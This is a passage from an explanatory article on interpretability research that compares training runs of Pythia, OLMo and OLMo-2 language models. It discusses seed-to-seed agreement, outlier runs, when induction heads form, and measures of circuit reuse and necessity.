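Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the models give the same answers. To compare each new run with the original, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

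$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaks at about 0.7 around step 1000, then falls to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stays there. If each question has four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that the two models agree on only 62.5% of the questions, although their overall scores are nearly equal.

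Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurs because all the models start out choosing the same wrong default answer, so it is probably not a sign of shared understanding.

They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and the names of people and places. The scores begin to rise around step 1,000 and mostly level off by step 10,000. The curves for different model sizes have an average correlation of 0.99, but this overstates how closely their timing matches, because any two curves that start low and end high correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later.

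The parts of the vectors that these classifiers rely on change fastest around step 2000 and then settle, roughly in line with the learning rate, which peaks at step 1430. All fifty runs use this learning rate schedule, so they can't show whether it determines how fast those parts change. Training a few more seeds with a longer or shorter warmup could test this.

### Two runs that went wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues called a run an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the fifty runs qualified, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. Both had sudden jumps in their training loss and sharp drops in accuracy.

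To look for earlier signs of trouble, the researchers summarized the weights at each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model that sorts the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs pass through the states in order. The two outliers enter the third state too early, never make the usual move to the fourth, and later fall back to an earlier state.

The departure begins long before the models' accuracy suffers, but it can't yet be used as a warning, because predictions of final accuracy from the sequence of states were reliable only when they used at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

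Seed 4 was probably the worse of the two runs. The paper lists what it calls regression coefficients for each seed, but these add up to zero across the ten seeds, as predicted scores would. If they are predicted scores, seed 4 ended 2.80 standard deviations below the average and seed 3 ended 0.57 below. Seed 4 would then account for most of the variation between the 410M runs.

The steps at which the weights change state are a poor guide to when anything else happens in training. In the 160M model, the first change comes at step 2000 in every run. In the 410M model, it comes at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even with outliers excluded. These eight runs reach similar accuracy, so a large difference in when the first change occurs has little visible effect on what the models can do.

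### Comparing circuits across seeds

Van der Wal and colleagues left comparing circuits across their seeds for future work. Yao and colleagues have since made part of this comparison, looking at the agreement neurons in ten versions of Pythia-410M. Dahiya and Blondin did not test any attention heads in their nine retrainings of Pythia-160M.

Comparing heads across seeds is harder than comparing accuracy because a head's number doesn't indicate its role. The heads in a layer all start as random matrices, so L8H9 in one run has no special connection to L8H9 in another. Researchers have to match heads by what they do, or compare which layers they are in. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that Rivière and Trott (2025) found the heads most responsible for telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word in different layers in different seeds.

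The six extra runs of Pythia-160M would allow a more exact test. In the original model, L8H9 learns to suppress the repeated name in IOI. If L8H9 also does this in the three runs that change only the data, the initial weights largely determine which head suppresses the name. If other heads do it instead, small differences in the text are enough to change which head does. In either case, the suppression could still appear at the same point in training.

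Van der Wal and colleagues suggest intervening during training to learn what triggers a circuit, because comparing seeds reveals less about the cause the more consistent their timelines are. Researchers could check what else changes early in the seeds where the circuit forms early, but if every seed forms it at nearly the same step, there is hardly any variation to explain.

### Induction heads in OLMo-1B and OLMoE

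Changing the recipe means leaving the Pythia suite. Some of the timeline clearly survives, since OLMo-1B and two GPT-2 runs also go through a period of preferring the wrong name. For induction heads, Xu applied the three-head test used on Pythia-1B to OLMo-1B and OLMoE as well:

| Model | Last tested checkpoint below three heads | First tested checkpoint with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1.07 billion tokens | 6.29 billion |
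| OLMo-1B | 10 billion | 23 billion |
| OLMoE | none available | 20 billion |

OLMoE's figure is only an upper limit on when its induction heads formed, because the model has no earlier public checkpoint. The heads could have formed at 1 billion tokens or at 19 billion.

The difference between Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B is more informative because their intervals don't overlap. By this test, OLMo-1B reached three heads later by a factor of at least 1.6. However, three heads is a more demanding milestone for OLMo-1B, whose final circuit contains only three, than for Pythia-1B, which had five above the threshold at 6.29 billion tokens.

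The difference might disappear if both models were dated by their first induction head. By Xu's figures for how much of the final circuit is present, OLMo-1B has one of its three heads in place at 2 billion tokens, its earliest public checkpoint. Pythia-1B's first strong induction head probably formed near that point too. But elsewhere in the paper, Xu dates the first appearance of induction in OLMo-1B to about 10 billion tokens, so the earlier date needs checking.

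The rule that Aoyama and colleagues fitted also suggests that induction scores in these models began to rise earlier than the dates in the table. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens in OLMo-1B, as in Pythia, and about 4.2 million in OLMoE. For steps of these sizes, the rule predicts that the rise starts at roughly 1 billion tokens in both models, whether the sequences are 2,048 or 4,096 tokens long. Neither model has a public checkpoint that early, so testing the prediction would require retraining the beginning of each run and saving more checkpoints.

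Induction heads may have started forming at a similar point in all three models, with the circuit then growing more slowly in OLMo-1B. The results therefore don't show that induction heads form at 6 billion tokens in one family and 20 billion in the others. If the circuit did grow more slowly in OLMo-1B, the cause could be the text, the architecture or chance, because there is only one run of each model.

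### Reuse and necessity in OLMo-2-1B

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) followed the circuits of OLMo-2-1B, a later model from Ai2, at ten checkpoints. The model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Pythia. Eight of the checkpoints are from the main stage of training, and the other two are from a final stage that used about 51 billion tokens of curated text and a falling learning rate.

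Most circuit studies extract one circuit for a whole set of prompts. Li and Subramani extracted one for each of 500 prompts per task, to find out whether the model uses the same components every time. They scored the model's 272 components (256 attention heads and 16 MLPs) with EAP-IG and kept a fixed percentage with the highest scores. The task circuit $S$ then consists of the components that appear in at least 95% of the circuits for single prompts. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to this common set:

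$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

where $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and $n$ is the number of prompts. If each circuit contains 27 components, about 10% of the model, and 14 of them recur on nearly every prompt, reuse is about 52%.

Necessity measures how much the task circuit matters. Li and Subramani set the circuit's components to zero, then did the same to a random group from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLPs:

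$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random group} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Suppose a model gets all the prompts right when it is intact, 80% of them right without the random group, and 20% right without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is then 60%.

With circuits of 27 components, reuse is highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline comes between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, reuse is 19% to 26% on IOI and lower on the other tasks (addition, true-or-false logic and three kinds of multiple-choice question). On the logic task, no component recurs on 95% of prompts by the end of the main stage.

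IOI gives the clearest results on whether circuits are necessary. For this test, Li and Subramani used larger circuits, starting from the top 30% of components for each prompt. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, the accuracy lost by removing the IOI circuit exceeded the loss from removing a random group of components by 50% to 70% of the model's accuracy. After the final stage, the difference was only 9% to 13%. On most of the other tasks, the model's accuracy was close to chance until the final stage, so removing components could not lower it much.

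### Other reasons for the two declines

The fall in reuse could mean that the model gradually comes to handle different prompts in different ways, or that its mechanism becomes smaller and more consistent. The second change could lower reuse because every circuit has to contain 27 components, even if only ten matter. If the model came to rely on the same ten heads for every prompt, the other 17 places would go to components with small and variable scores, and reuse would be about 37%. Yao and colleagues saw Pythia's agreement circuits shrink in a similar way.

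High reuse early in training is also hard to interpret. When OLMo-2-1B can't yet do a task, it has no working circuit for that task, and the components that recur may be ones that affect every prediction. The fifty Pythia runs likewise give the most similar answers when they perform worst.

Necessity has a related problem because it depends on reuse. After the final stage, reuse on IOI falls to 7%, or about two components out of 27. When fewer components recur, the task circuit is smaller, and removing it usually does less damage. The larger circuits in the necessity test may have shrunk in the same way. Part of necessity's fall from 50–70% to 9–13% could come from the rule that a component must appear on 95% of prompts.

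Necessity can also fall because removing the random group does more damage after the final stage, even if the circuit is as important as before. This is a real possibility in a model with only 272 components. On a task about the colours of objects, removing a random group after the final stage reduced accuracy from 93–98% to 38–63%.

A more direct test would identify the components in the IOI circuit at the end of the main stage and remove the same components after the final stage. If accuracy still collapsed, the model would still be relying on the old circuit. If accuracy barely changed, other components would have either taken over the task or become able to do it as well.

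These circuits may also not be specific to their tasks. In five finished models from other families, Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads, including one attention sink. If OLMo-2-1B is similar, much of what the method finds early in training may be components that many tasks use rather than a circuit for IOI.

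The extracted circuit also depends on the method. When the researchers repeated the extraction with relevance patching, which calculates the gradients differently, the resulting circuit had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23 with the EAP-IG circuit for the same task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks were more similar, at 0.56.

### Do circuits stay put?

Tigges and colleagues found that the IOI algorithm in Pythia stays the same after it forms, although individual heads come and go. The results for OLMo-2-1B seem to point the other way, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

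| | Tigges and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | OLMo-2-1B |
| Length of training | 300 billion tokens | About 4 trillion tokens |
| Training text | One mixture throughout | Curated text in the final stage |
| Size of a circuit | Smallest found that keeps 80% of performance | Fixed share of components for each prompt |
| What they compared | Circuits at different checkpoints | Circuits for different prompts at one checkpoint |

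The last difference is the most important because reuse doesn't compare heads between checkpoints. Reuse could stay the same even if a model replaced every head in its circuit. It could also fall with no change in the heads, if the scores varied more between prompts. The decline in OLMo-2-1B therefore doesn't contradict the claim about Pythia, but it does show that one list of components can describe the model less well late in training than early on.

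Most of the decline in reuse happened before the curated stage began, so the curated text can't explain it. The length of training might explain it. Pythia's training ends at 300 billion tokens, partway through the period in which reuse in OLMo-2-1B fell most. Stability up to that point is weak evidence of what would happen over the next 3.7 trillion tokens.

OLMo-2-1B's final training stage is an obvious possible cause of the fall in necessity on IOI, but both the text and the learning rate changed in that stage. Pythia's learning rate also falls towards the end of training, and its IOI algorithm stays stable, which is weak evidence that the change in text is responsible. Rerunning OLMo-2-1B's final stage with the original text and the same fall in learning rate would separate the two effects.

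Xu's screening compares heads between checkpoints and finds that turnover varies by model. In OLMoE, the turnover extends beyond induction heads. Of 37 heads that attended strongly to their own position early in training, 22 later fell below the threshold and 29 others rose above it, so the early and late groups have a Jaccard similarity of 0.23. In Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, fewer than ten heads of this type dropped out. As with the induction heads, one run isn't enough to tell whether OLMoE's architecture is the cause.

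### Confirming a link in more than one setting

Biderman and colleagues argue in a position paper that a science of AI has to explain how training produces a model's behaviour, not just describe finished models. On circuits, they say that researchers who link a mechanism to an ability should confirm the link throughout training and in different settings, such as other seeds, model sizes and training data.

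Part of the argument is that researchers who average over seeds treat the differences between them as noise, perhaps without noticing. If a different neuron detects indirect objects in each run, the neuron's index is a detail of that run, and a theory should describe what stays the same across runs. Biderman and colleagues cite the Pythia results as an example, since the high-level mechanisms were consistent while the individual components fluctuated. They add that in some settings even the high-level mechanisms differ between runs, so researchers can't assume that some level of description will be stable.

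They also give a case in which looking only at finished models misled people. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single class of object, so they seemed like a promising way to interpret the network. Later work found that such neurons harm performance, and a study of the training process explained them as leftovers from early training.

Biderman and colleagues' main example of success is induction heads. Olsson and colleagues linked these heads to in-context learning, and later studies followed the link through training. Biderman and colleagues conclude that "we can be confident in the link" when an association holds up in this way. But the later studies also weakened the original claim. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads hardly affected learning from examples in the larger models they tested.

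Seeing two changes occur together in many runs doesn't always show that one caused the other. If the end of the warmup caused both induction heads and better use of context, the two would appear together in all fifty Pythia runs without either causing the other. Biderman and colleagues point to a better approach in work by Chen and colleagues (2024), who changed when a language model developed internal syntactic structure and found that its grammatical abilities depended on that timing. An equivalent experiment for Pythia would delay induction heads in several seeds, keep the warmup and the training text the same, and measure whether in-context learning also develops later in all of them.
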